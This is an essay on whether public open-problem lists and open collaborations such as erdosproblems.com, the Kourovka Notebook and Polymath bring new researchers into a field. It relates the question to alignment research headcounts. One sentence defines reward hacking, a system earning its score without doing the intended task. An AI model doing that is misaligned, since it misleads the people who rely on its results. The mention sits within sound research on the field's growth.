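# Do Public Open-Problem Lists and Informal Groups Grow a Research Field?

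## What would count as growing a research field?

An open problem is a research question that someone has stated and nobody has answered. Mathematicians have published collections of open problems for well over a century, and the best known is still David Hilbert's 23 from 1900. Since 2009, some mathematicians have also worked on such problems together in public, on blogs and wikis. People without academic posts have been meeting to study and do research on their own for much longer. Organisers in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to detect when they do not, have borrowed all three practices, hoping to add researchers faster than universities and AI companies can train them. How reasonable that hope is depends on what happened in mathematics and computer science, and on what counts as growth.

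### Three formats, and what "outside" means

A problem list is a public collection of open problems that anyone may try. Unlike Hilbert's lecture, it is maintained, meaning that somebody adds questions, corrects faulty statements and marks what people have solved. One example is the Erdős problems website, which gathers questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An open collaboration is a research project conducted in public online that accepts contributions from anyone, such as the Polymath projects that the mathematician Timothy Gowers started on a blog. An informal group is a study circle, reading group or volunteer laboratory that awards no degree and, at least at first, employs nobody. EleutherAI began this way in 2020, as a chat server where volunteers set out to build large language models in the open, and only later hired staff. These formats can overlap. A comment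 thread under a listed problem can turn into a collaboration, and a study group may spend a year on somebody's list.

"Outside established institutions" means without a university post or a job at an AI company. Because the definition depends only on employment, it includes well-paid researchers at nonprofits. It also includes civil servants at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, even though the institute is not informal. Undergraduates are a borderline case because they hold no post but have lecturers to ask.

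It also matters whether "outside" describes where people start or where they end up. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes for people outside the academic and company hiring pipelines. Most of these programmes ask for neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. Many are fellowships: fixed-term programmes that pair selected newcomers with experienced researchers, usually with a stipend. Someone who goes from a reading group through a fellowship to a job at Anthropic has added to the field and is no longer an outsider. Both facts are worth recording separately.

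### Proof assistants

If strangers may submit work, somebody has to check it, and in mathematics software can now do much of the checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every step of a proof written in its language. The author writes the definitions, the statement, and an argument in which each inference must match one of a small set of logical rules. For example, to prove that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers from zero up, the author can prove the case where b is zero and then show that the claim for any b implies the claim for b + 1. If the author skips a fact that the argument needs, the program reports an unfinished goal. A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not the author. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. A careless definition can turn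 a hard theorem into a trivial one, and the software will accept a proof of the trivial one. Authors can also assume extra axioms or leave marked gaps, but the software can list these on request. A person therefore still has to read the definitions, the statement and the list of assumptions, but these may fill only a page even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

### Alignment research and its size

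Some alignment researchers run experiments, such as training a model to misbehave and testing whether a monitor detects it. Others do mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Fewer work on theory. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda built around five technical problems. One was reward hacking, where a system earns its score without doing the task its designers intended.

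Almost nobody counts alignment researchers separately. The available counts use the looser label "AI safety", which also includes work against deliberate misuse. On employers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 35 laboratories whose papers were collected for the study. The list includes companies such as Anthropic and Meta, university centres, the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

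The newest full headcount dates from 2025. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research (two people at half time make one) and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. McAleese went through staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work for each organisation and then made what the post frankly describes as an intuitive guess. Sorted by type of employer, the technical total of 604 divides like this:

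| Employer | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
| University groups and centres | 131 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |

By this count, more than half the field already works outside universities, the large AI companies and government. But the last row includes venture-style companies such as Goodfire, an interpretability start-up with 29 people. It also includes organisations such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and Constellation, where many staff presumably support other people's research.

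The company row is probably too low. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full time, and a commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, where the table has 30. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean perhaps 300 people. If 300 is right, the total rises to about 810 and the last row's share falls from 55% to 41%. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went upward, and suggested that the true number might be 50% higher, or double. McAleese attributed part of the revision to a change of method. A fair estimate seems to be 600 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025, and more now, since the post's fitted growth rate is 21% a year.

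A headcount also doesn't measure research capacity, which is the number of people able to do useful research in a field, weighted by how much they produce and how long they stay. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) starts from the premise that few organisations beyond a handful of leading companies and academic groups can carry out difficult alignment work at production speed. The paper asserts this scarcity in its introduction without measuring it, then tests whether IT consultancies could supply the missing engineers. Nothing in McAleese's table contradicts the premise, since three hundred people spread over some forty small organisations could well produce less than the same number in three large ones.

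### Attention, contributions, results and people who stay

People who run lists and groups tend to report whichever number they have, but the numbers measure different outcomes. Attention is the number of people who hear about a project, visit the page or apply. A contribution is anything people submit, from a corrected reference to a partial argument. A result is a contribution that experts accept as new and correct, such as a theorem, a working tool or an experiment that holds up. The last outcome is researchers who stay, usually measured by retention, the share of newcomers still doing research in the field after a stated time.

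Any of these can grow without the others. For example, an amateur who solves a listed problem and then goes back to a day job adds a result but no researcher. A reading group may prove nothing, yet lead one of its members to start a doctorate and publish five years later.

Alignment research already has examples of the gap. At MATS, according to the forum post *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, applications from would-be fellows grow by a factor of 1.8 a year while "deployed research talent" grows by 1.25. Over three years that would mean almost six times the applications and twice the researchers. (The post is by a founder in the field who declares a conflict of interest and admits to thin evidence, but the declared interest is in raising the standing of founders, and these figures do not flatter the programme.)

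Published papers have also grown much faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva and Oduro were concerned with what the field leaves out, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so there were roughly 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,300 in 2025. At McAleese's estimate of 21% a year, technical staff would grow only 2.6-fold in five years. That estimate is too low, because McAleese counted each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, which inflates the early totals. But no plausible correction closes the gap. Much of the rise in papers probably comes from machine-learning researchers who wrote a paper or two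 on safety and would not say they had joined the field.

### A formula

For the question of whether a format adds researchers, the outcomes fit into one line:

researchers added = people reached × share who try × share who produce something × share who stay × share who would not have come anyway

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem list reaches 10,000 people and 2% of them, or 200, try a problem. If 10% of those 200 produce something, 20 remain. If 30% of those 20 are still doing research at the chosen date, 6 remain. If half of those 6 would have entered the field without the list, the list added 3 researchers.

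10,000 × 2% × 10% × 30% × 50% = 3

Three researchers from 10,000 readers need not be a failure if the list takes up one person's evenings. The arithmetic is more useful for showing where effort would help most than for judging success. Doubling the readership would double the number of researchers only if the new readers were as keen as the old ones, and publicity usually reaches the keenest first. Raising retention from 30% to 60% would also double the number on paper, and the organiser would have to look after 20 people rather than find another 10,000 readers.

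The share who would not have come anyway is the easiest to get wrong, because it is a share of the people who stayed, not of everyone who took part. Suppose half of the 20 producers would have entered the field anyway. Those ten are also the most likely to stay. If five of the six who stay are from that group, the list has added one researcher, not three.

Few real figures exist for these shares, but Roytburg and Miller's data give a rough proxy for how many people stay in the field. Across twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, they found 20,690 people who had written papers on AI safety or AI ethics, of whom only 4,564 (22%) had two or more such papers. This share understates retention in some ways, because anyone whose first paper came out in 2025 had little time to publish a second, and company researchers often do not publish. It also overstates retention, because someone with two papers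 in one year under the same supervisor has not necessarily stayed. The data are still good reason not to treat a count of authors as a count of researchers, since 9,634 of these people had written on safety but not ethics, about sixteen times McAleese's technical headcount.

### Why the evidence misleads

A selection effect is a bias that occurs when the people who join a programme, or answer a survey about it, differ from those who don't. If a fellowship picks its strongest applicants and most of them later hold research jobs, that is little evidence that its teaching helped, since they might have done as well without it. Surveys of former participants can add a second bias if people still in research are more likely to reply. Suppose 50 of 100 alumni are still in research. If 40 of those 50 answer the survey, but only 10 of the 50 who left do, the organisers will report 80% retention when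 the true rate is 50%.

Researchers can fix the survey problem with a tedious but simple step, which is to look up every former participant in public records of papers and jobs, whether or not they reply. For admissions, the best evidence would come from a lottery among applicants who meet the admission standard. If organisers will not hold one, a researcher can compare applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. Both methods are limited by small numbers. Detecting a rise in retention from 30% to 50% with reasonable confidence takes a little over 90 people in each comparison group, and few informal groups ever have that many members.

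Survivorship bias is the error of judging a format by its remembered successes and leaving out its forgotten failures. McAleese's table could easily lead to this error. Only three of its 70 technical organisations have a year of closure, 2024 in each case, and one of the three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reappears in the companion table as an advocacy group. McAleese wanted to know the field's present size and searched for groups through the traces they leave, so the low count doesn't show that alignment organisations rarely fail. A volunteer group that dissolved in 2019, for example, has no staff page. Informal groups are the hardest to find because they have no accounts and no legal existence.

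To correct for this, someone has to list the cases at the start and follow every one, including the failures. Researchers can do this even in retrospect for projects announced online, because most old blog posts and forum announcements survive. They can collect every project announced in a given year and find out what became of each.

Even a complete list with a perfect response rate would not give the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the open-problem list, project or group. Someone may solve a problem a year after an editor lists it because the listing attracted them, or because the necessary technique had just become available and three people were already working on the problem. Asking participants whether they would have come anyway is easy and better than nothing, but people are not good at knowing this about themselves,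 and gratitude to whoever is asking may affect their answers.

Stronger evidence needs a comparison. An editor could choose at random which problems to publicise. Without randomisation, researchers could compare listed problems with unlisted ones of similar age, subject and prominence, or check whether the rate of solutions changes when problems are listed. Editors may add a problem because it has become active, however, so a rise after listing may not be an effect of the list.

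Another weakness of comparing individuals is that it can overstate a field's growth where jobs or mentors are limited. If a newcomer becomes a researcher by taking the only opening at a small laboratory, a comparison with rejected applicants will show a large effect. But if somebody else would have filled the post, the field has gained only the difference between the two people. Measuring that gain would require comparing whole cities or subfields that have the format with others that don't.

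## Have public lists of mathematical problems brought people into research?

Hilbert's list is the usual example of one that shaped a field. He presented ten of his problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and later published all 23. Mathematicians agree that nine now have complete solutions. Several others have partial or disputed solutions, and the fourth and twenty-third are too vague to establish what would count as an answer. Work on the rest continues. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of the eighth problem.

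The people who solved Hilbert's problems were already mathematicians. Max Dehn, who settled the third within the year, had been Hilbert's student. Yuri Matiyasevich finished the tenth in 1970, after Julia Robinson, Hilary Putnam and Martin Davis had done much of the work. Paul Cohen received a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, for work on the first. So Hilbert's list influenced what researchers worked on for most of a century. We don't know whether it also brought more people into research, because nobody tracked its readers.

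### Newcomers and the older lists

The Scottish Book is better evidence, because young mathematicians wrote in it and the entries carry names. It was a notebook that mathematicians in Lwów (then in Poland, now Lviv in Ukraine) kept at a café. Mauldin, in *Some problems from the Scottish Book*, counts 193 problems, all from 1935 to 1941. The last date in the book is 31 May 1941, according to Stanisław Ulam's account in MacTutor's *The Scottish Book*, and German troops occupied the city that summer. According to Tel Aviv University's *The Scottish Book*, about three quarters of the problems have been solved, but that page is undated and gives no basis for the figure.

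*90+ Years of the Scottish Book* (Domoradzki, Stawiska and Zarichnyi, 2026) traces what the junior mathematicians did. The two youngest regulars, Ulam and Mark Kac, mostly posed problems. Ulam posed or helped to pose about 60 of the book's 193 problems and solved one. In Problem 38, he asked how likely it is that everyone in a group is connected through chains of randomly chosen friends, anticipating the theory of random graphs by more than 20 years. Józef Marcinkiewicz, who came for a year on a scholarship, solved three problems but already had a doctorate.

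Andrzej Turowicz is the best candidate for someone whom a problem list drew into research, but he seems to have had an academic job before he solved a problem from it. He took a master's degree in 1928 and then taught in high schools for several years. Lwów Polytechnic appointed him a senior assistant in 1937. He solved Problem 109 with Stefan Kaczmarz, and the note crediting the solution is dated March 1938. He earned a doctorate in 1946 by answering a question that two other contributors had posed outside the book.

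Group theorists, who study symmetry in the abstract, have kept the Kourovka Notebook going since 1965, when Mikhail Kargapolov proposed it at a symposium near Sverdlovsk. More than 500 people have contributed problems, according to *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), an online edition that the editors have since updated to the 21st issue of 2026. Mathematicians have solved over three quarters of the problems in the first two issues. The editors describe the notebook as a way for researchers to communicate, and they are probably right that its users are researchers. Computational geometers have had a similar online list, the Open Problems Project, since 2001. It started with 30 published questions.

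| List | Dates | Problems | Solved | Known solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems | 1900 | 23 | 9 in full, others in part | Established mathematicians and their students |
| Scottish Book | 1935–1941 | 193 | About three quarters (rough) | University mathematicians, including junior staff |
| Kourovka Notebook | 1965 to now | 150 new in 2026 alone | Over three quarters of the first two issues | Mostly group theorists |
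| erdosproblems.com | 2023 to now | 1,221 in October 2026 | 47% | Mostly professionals, joined since 2025 by hobbyists and undergraduates |

The shares in the table are weak evidence of which list worked best, because Hilbert chose famous, hard problems and Bloom's site includes many that people had solved before the site existed.

### Why some lists lasted

A famous author helps a list at the start, but the Kourovka Notebook has continued for half a century since Kargapolov's death. Prizes don't seem essential either. In the Scottish Book, Stanisław Mazur offered a bottle of wine for one solution. Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, attached $10 or $25 to some and thousands of dollars to a few he thought important or difficult. He died in 1996, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a foundation in Iowa has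 promised to honour the bounties. Few large ones are left, though. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) mentions only two apparently open Erdős problems worth more than $1,000, so money is unlikely to be what draws people to the other 600 or so open problems.

Selection probably matters more. Ulam recalled that the Lwów mathematicians were supposed to discuss a question at length before anyone wrote it in the book, although a few trivial ones still got through. The Kourovka editors remove a problem if its author decides that it was ill-conceived or is no longer topical. They publish a new issue every two to four years, each time correcting old statements and reporting solutions. This upkeep may be the most essential part of a list that tells readers which problems are still open.

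The older of two websites on Erdős's problems covers only graph theory, the study of networks of points and links, and has 170 problems. It began in 2010 as a summer project for students of the mathematician Fan Chung, according to UCSD's *About this Website*. UCSD's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* describes the plan as a "living version" of the collection, which would show the cash prizes and be updated whenever somebody made progress. The credits name five students and list no work by any of them after 2012. This suggests that the updates have stopped, though the site is still online and somebody may be editing it without being credited. If they have stopped, Erdős's name and prize money were not enough to keep the list updated once the students who typed it had moved on.

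Thomas Bloom's newer site has problems by the same famous mathematician and many of the same prizes, but Bloom wanted the list for his own research and has kept working on it. The two sites also differ in scope and in the decade they started, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How erdosproblems.com grew

Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, works in a field where Erdős left many questions, and he found it hard to keep track of which were still open. Early in 2023 he started a list for himself. He had ChatGPT write the code for a website and put a couple of hundred problems on it so that he could reach them from anywhere, half expecting that nobody else would use it. He hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard and interesting ones.

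Each problem has its own page with a statement, a status such as "open" or "solved", references and what is known so far. Readers can also press buttons to mark a problem as tractable or difficult, say they are working on it, or offer to collaborate, but they seem to do so sparingly. As of December 2025, nobody had pressed any of them on the page for Problem 164. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, saved in June 2026 when that problem was briefly famous, listed one user offering to collaborate.

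According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the solution. In August 2025 some colleagues suggested a comment section, and Bloom added one, again with ChatGPT's help. By then the site had nearly 1,000 problems. Most comments were short, such as an example or a remark that the problem looked hard, but some threads became long discussions between strangers.

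A visitor could also help without proving anything. Bloom thanks volunteers by name on each problem page for fixing typos, supplying references and suggesting problems. Terence Tao, a well-known mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked for help connecting the problems to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians look up number patterns. He made the request in a blog post republished on thenote.app as *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*. Someone who can compute the first few terms of a sequence can do this without knowing how to solve the related problem.

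### Who joined

The fourth most prolific commenter on the site, Wouter van Doorn, works for a company that handles customer service for other firms. About ten years earlier he had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. In October 2025 he left the first comment on Problem 1102, which concerns numbers with no repeated prime factor, and in early November he posted progress he had made without AI. Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, and the two went back and forth until van Doorn convinced him.

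Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the site had "honestly changed my life". He used to work alone, but now people write to him with ideas and ask if he wants to join in. He has also contributed to other people's results. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) credits suggestions by van Doorn and two other commenters, and an idea from OpenAI's GPT-5 model, for the solution of Problem 848.

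It is less clear that the site made van Doorn a researcher. In 2024, before it had a comment section, he took six months' leave from his job to do mathematics, partly because he wanted to finish his own projects before AI could do them better. He did find colleagues on the site, and they may be the harder thing to find for someone outside a university. In the formula for researchers added, finding colleagues would raise the share who stay more than the share who try.

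Kevin Barreto and Liam Price met in the summer of 2025 on a chat server about AI. Barreto was a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had studied some mathematics at college before leaving. In December they began feeding Erdős problems to publicly available AI models in batches. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that a model had solved Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

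By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find a precedent for it. Barreto used a program called Aristotle to check the logic. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the site's most prolific commenter, used ChatGPT to write up the result, then posted it. The work involved at least three people, none of whom was a professor.

Their best-known result came in April, when Price gave Problem 1196 to a newer model without knowing the problem's history. It asks how large a certain sum can be for a set of big numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in his 2022 doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the model used a formula that was familiar in neighbouring areas but that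 nobody had tried here. Barreto saw that it might matter and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor", and he and Tao had to work out what it was meant to show before they could shorten it. In May, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, announced the resulting paper, whose eight authors include Barreto and Price.

Price says that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from the models. He has relied on Barreto to find people who are able and willing to check them. This has worked for Price, but the number of experts willing to read a stranger's proof limits how many people can do the same.

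Lichtman's thesis settled one of the problems on Bloom's list, but Lichtman started on the problem at a university, with a supervisor, before the site opened. Researchers were already training on Erdős's questions through papers, letters and seminars. Noga Alon of Princeton, for example, has solved a few dozen of them. The site seems to be new in that someone without a department could take part.

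### Errors and the cost of upkeep

A problem labelled "open" on Bloom's site may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* roughly defines the label as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label.

Old solutions can be hard to find because their authors may not have known that they were solving an Erdős problem, or may have used different vocabulary. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the reviewer for the standard mathematical index missed it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Mehtaab Sawhney, now a mathematician at Columbia University, spent a while as a graduate student on Problem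 490 before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", would not have helped much in a search. A graduate student can recover from such a setback, but a newcomer who spends a first year's evenings on a solved problem may well give up.

AI has made these gaps easier to find. In October 2025 Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to every problem marked open. They found solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had solved ten unsolved problems. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing solutions. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but the search improved the list.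 Bloom, Tao and others soon began posting failed searches as well, so readers can now see that an AI model looked for solutions to some of the problems and found none.

The most careful measurement of the list's condition comes from a Google DeepMind project. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent in December 2025 on all 700 problems then marked open. The agent checked its own answers and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Human mathematicians then graded them and reached a clear verdict on 200:

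| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question, with a solution already published | 9 |
| Correct for the intended question and apparently new | 4 |

In five of the nine published cases the agent found the existing solution, and in the other four it worked out an answer that somebody later found in the literature. Two of the four new results settle only one part of a multi-part problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and some were at the level of student exercises.

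Most of the 50 correct answers to unintended questions arose because the team had not given the agent the site's conventions on technical terms, so they don't show that Bloom's list is full of bad statements. Others came from the list itself or from Erdős. In Problem 75, Bloom had accurately copied a statement that Erdős got wrong in one of his papers. Bloom often has to work out the most sensible version of a question before posting it, and deciding a problem's status can also take judgement. He wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) that if someone proves a statement for all large numbers and leaves a finite calculation for the rest, whether to call the problem solved is partly "a matter of taste".

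All this takes expert time. Feng and colleagues, a team of 24, found that the slowest part of the project was the last step, checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. They at one point counted nine new results, but further searching reduced that to four. A proof assistant can't do this part of the work because it can't check whether someone has already published the same argument.

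Long AI-written papers have since added to the load. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has generated, checked and written up the proof. No human has read them, and Bloom expects that none will. Even if some are correct, the people who post them get no reply like the one van Doorn got from Tao, so they learn very little from posting.

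Khukhro and Mazurov have a modest remedy for the same difficulty in group theory. If an AI system has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed, they mark the problem with a sign, continue to treat it as unsolved, and invite anyone to confirm the solution or find a mistake. The sign at least warns readers, and checking a marked proof might suit a strong student looking for a way into research, though the editors would still have to find that student.

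### Results, contributions and who stayed

The number of solved problems on Bloom's site is growing faster than before. The 111 changes between January 2024 and August 2025 average between five and six a month. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems tracks later versions of the database, in which the number of resolved problems rose by 147 from October 2025 to April 2026, or 21 a month. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the second includes any problems that were already solved when Bloom added them to the list, but the increase is too large for such additions to explain all of it.

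The comment section opened just before the rise, but the monthly figures don't fit very well with it being the cause. Willems counts 32 newly resolved problems in October, 3 in November, 27 in December, 35 in January, fewer than 10 in each of the next two months, and 33 in April. A growing community would probably produce steadier numbers. The October burst coincided with the GPT-5 literature search, and in December and January hobbyists and companies were trying new models on the list. The comment section may have helped people check and combine what the models produced, but no one can separate its effect from that of the models.

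Also, many of the problems newly marked as solved had been solved before. In February 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly through literature search. A rediscovered proof is useful to the site's users, but it should count for much less than a new one as a measure of research.

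People were still doing a good deal of the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied a public register of AI activity on the Erdős problems through June 2026. The register has at least 116 entries for collaborations with a significant human part, and at least 57 for cases in which AI worked more or less alone and no earlier solution was found. It understates the human share because it leaves out work people did without AI. Smaller contributions are easier to count. According to Willems, by 17 October 2026 the database linked 358 problems to 474 number sequences, 107 of which had entered the encyclopedia since the database began.

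The list certainly drew the attention of AI companies. Lichtman explains that Erdős's questions were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until Bloom collected them, and that companies then saw they could use the collection as a test. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom, its second author, writes that many of the problems AI solved had been obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the site made them popular. This is some evidence that the list caused some of these results, because forgotten problems were unlikely to be solved so soon by coincidence. But Bloom adds that many of the solutions were simple variations on known techniques, which makes the results less valuable.

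Nobody has measured how many newcomers stay. Bloom opened the comments in August 2025, so a two-year retention figure can't exist before August 2027. By then it will be hard to interpret, because AI companies were solving problems on the list themselves from May 2026, and newcomers may leave for that reason alone. So far the evidence consists of a few magazine profiles, and journalists choose people with good stories.

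The people in the profiles did stay for a while. Barreto is an author of both the Gemini paper from early 2026 and the May paper on Problem 1196. The Kourovka Notebook's entry for Problem 3.46 cites a 2026 paper with a W. van Doorn among its four authors. This is probably the same person, and if so, he has moved on from Erdős's problems to another list and another branch of mathematics. Researchers do this, although van Doorn still had his day job when Quanta Magazine interviewed him.

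None of the three clearly became a researcher because of the site. Barreto was already studying mathematics at Cambridge and might well have gone into research anyway, and van Doorn had taken leave to do mathematics before he could have met anyone in the comments. Price is the least likely of the three to have published in number theory without the list, but he depends on others to tell him whether a proof is right. Bloom was surprised that, up to the spring of 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public AI models rather than from AI companies. Outsiders clearly produced results, but three people are too few to estimate how many of them would add to the field's research capacity two years later.

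Because the comments are public, someone could still follow up everyone who posted in the autumn of 2025. The hard part would be identifying the people behind the usernames.

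## Who did the work in the Polymath projects?

The comments on Bloom's site are too recent to show what became of the people who wrote them. The Polymath projects have a similar public record going back to 2009, and several groups of researchers have counted who wrote what in it.

Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge proposed the Polymath format in a blog post in January 2009. He wanted to know whether many people could solve one hard problem together in public, even if the problem did not divide naturally into separate tasks. In his ground rules, he asked participants to post short comments with a single idea each, and not to go away and calculate on paper first. He especially welcomed half-formed ideas. Mathematicians usually keep their early attempts private, and may spend months on an approach that a colleague could have ruled out in minutes. Gowers hoped to save that time by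 having everyone think aloud.

The discussion ran in numbered comments on Timothy Gowers's blog and later on Terence Tao's as well. After about a hundred comments, Gowers or Tao would summarise the thread and open a new one. Participants kept background material on a wiki. They signed their papers with a collective name, D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials come from the first problem they worked on.

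### How Polymath1 found its proof

That problem was the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of digits. The nine strings of length two made from the digits 1, 2 and 3 can be pictured as the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. A "combinatorial line" is the set of strings you get by starting with a string that has an x in at least one place and setting every x to 1, then 2, then 3. For example, 1x gives 11, 12 and 13, which is a row, and xx gives 11, 22 and 33, which is a diagonal. The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) is not a combinatorial line, because one digit rises while the other falls.

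At length two, someone can choose at most six of the nine strings without including a complete line. Leaving out 11, 23 and 32 breaks every line, while leaving out only two strings would keep at least one row whole. According to the theorem, for any fixed number of digits, the largest share of strings anyone can choose without including a complete line shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. In symbols, c(n, k)/kⁿ tends to 0 as n grows, where c(n, k) is the size of the largest line-free set of strings of length n made from k digits.

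Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of systems when the same rule is applied repeatedly. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, which would argue directly about sets of strings and their sizes. He aimed only at the case of three digits, and would have settled for learning why his suggested approach could not work. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010) explains that Gowers had chosen the problem carefully, since everyone knew the theorem was true and other mathematicians had already found combinatorial proofs of closely related results.

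Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 observations of his own. Six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. Michael Nielsen describes them in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”* as a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors. A few days later, Tao started a second line of work on his blog, looking for the largest line-free sets among short strings. On 10 March, 37 days after the start, Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof. It covered the whole theorem, not just the three-digit case, and used a different approach from the one he had suggested. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments. Writing up the proof took months longer, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, published it in 2012.

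### A few people wrote most of it

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but ended up with "a handful, all of whom I knew personally", as quoted in Nielsen (2009), *The Polymath project*. Nielsen counted 23 people with a notable contribution on the project's timeline, but about six did most of the work. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) describes all six as professional mathematicians and "usual suspects" in the field. Boris Bukh, a Cambridge mathematician who made important early contributions, stopped after a few days because the project was taking up his time and he felt he was repeating what others had done.

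Cranshaw and Kittur made the first detailed count in their paper *The Polymath Project* (2011), mapping how 1,228 comments by 39 people referred to one another. They treated a comment as important if it was a milestone on the participants' timeline, contributed to a milestone, set off many other comments or usefully linked other contributions. A small percentage of people wrote most of the content, but almost everyone wrote something influential. Some people posted only a few comments, yet these ranked among the most important.

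Cranshaw and Kittur also estimated each person's seniority from citation counts. *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that seniority did not correlate with how much people wrote or how important their contributions were. This is limited evidence that outsiders can take part on equal terms, because the comparison covers only the 39 people who chose to contribute and leaves out readers who gave up. Citation counts also don't distinguish a schoolteacher from a new graduate student, since both may have none.

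Jason Dyer, the Arizona mathematics teacher who posted on the first day, seems to have helped. He could not follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle did not relate to the main problem in the way he had expected, but *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) reports that his work on it contributed significantly to the final proof.

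Few people followed Dyer's example later on, because most of the core group had joined very early. Latecomers had to read hundreds of comments in order, work out which ones still mattered, learn the background and then find something to do. Nielsen's *On scaling up the Polymath project* compares this with open-source software, where a newcomer needs to understand only the current code, and often only a small part of it. Some later collaborations were easier to join. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes one in which participants worked out which algebraic laws imply which others, so even a small batch of implications counted as progress. The Busy Beaver Challenge similarly divided its work into separate computer programs to analyse.

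The imbalance continued in later Polymath projects. Researchers collected all the posts from Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15, which each had 57 to 199 contributors. (Their count for Polymath1 must be broader than Cranshaw and Kittur's 39.) In four of the five projects, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active 20% wrote that share. People also replied to others about as active as themselves more often than chance would predict, so occasional contributors had less contact with the core group than one might expect in an open comment thread.

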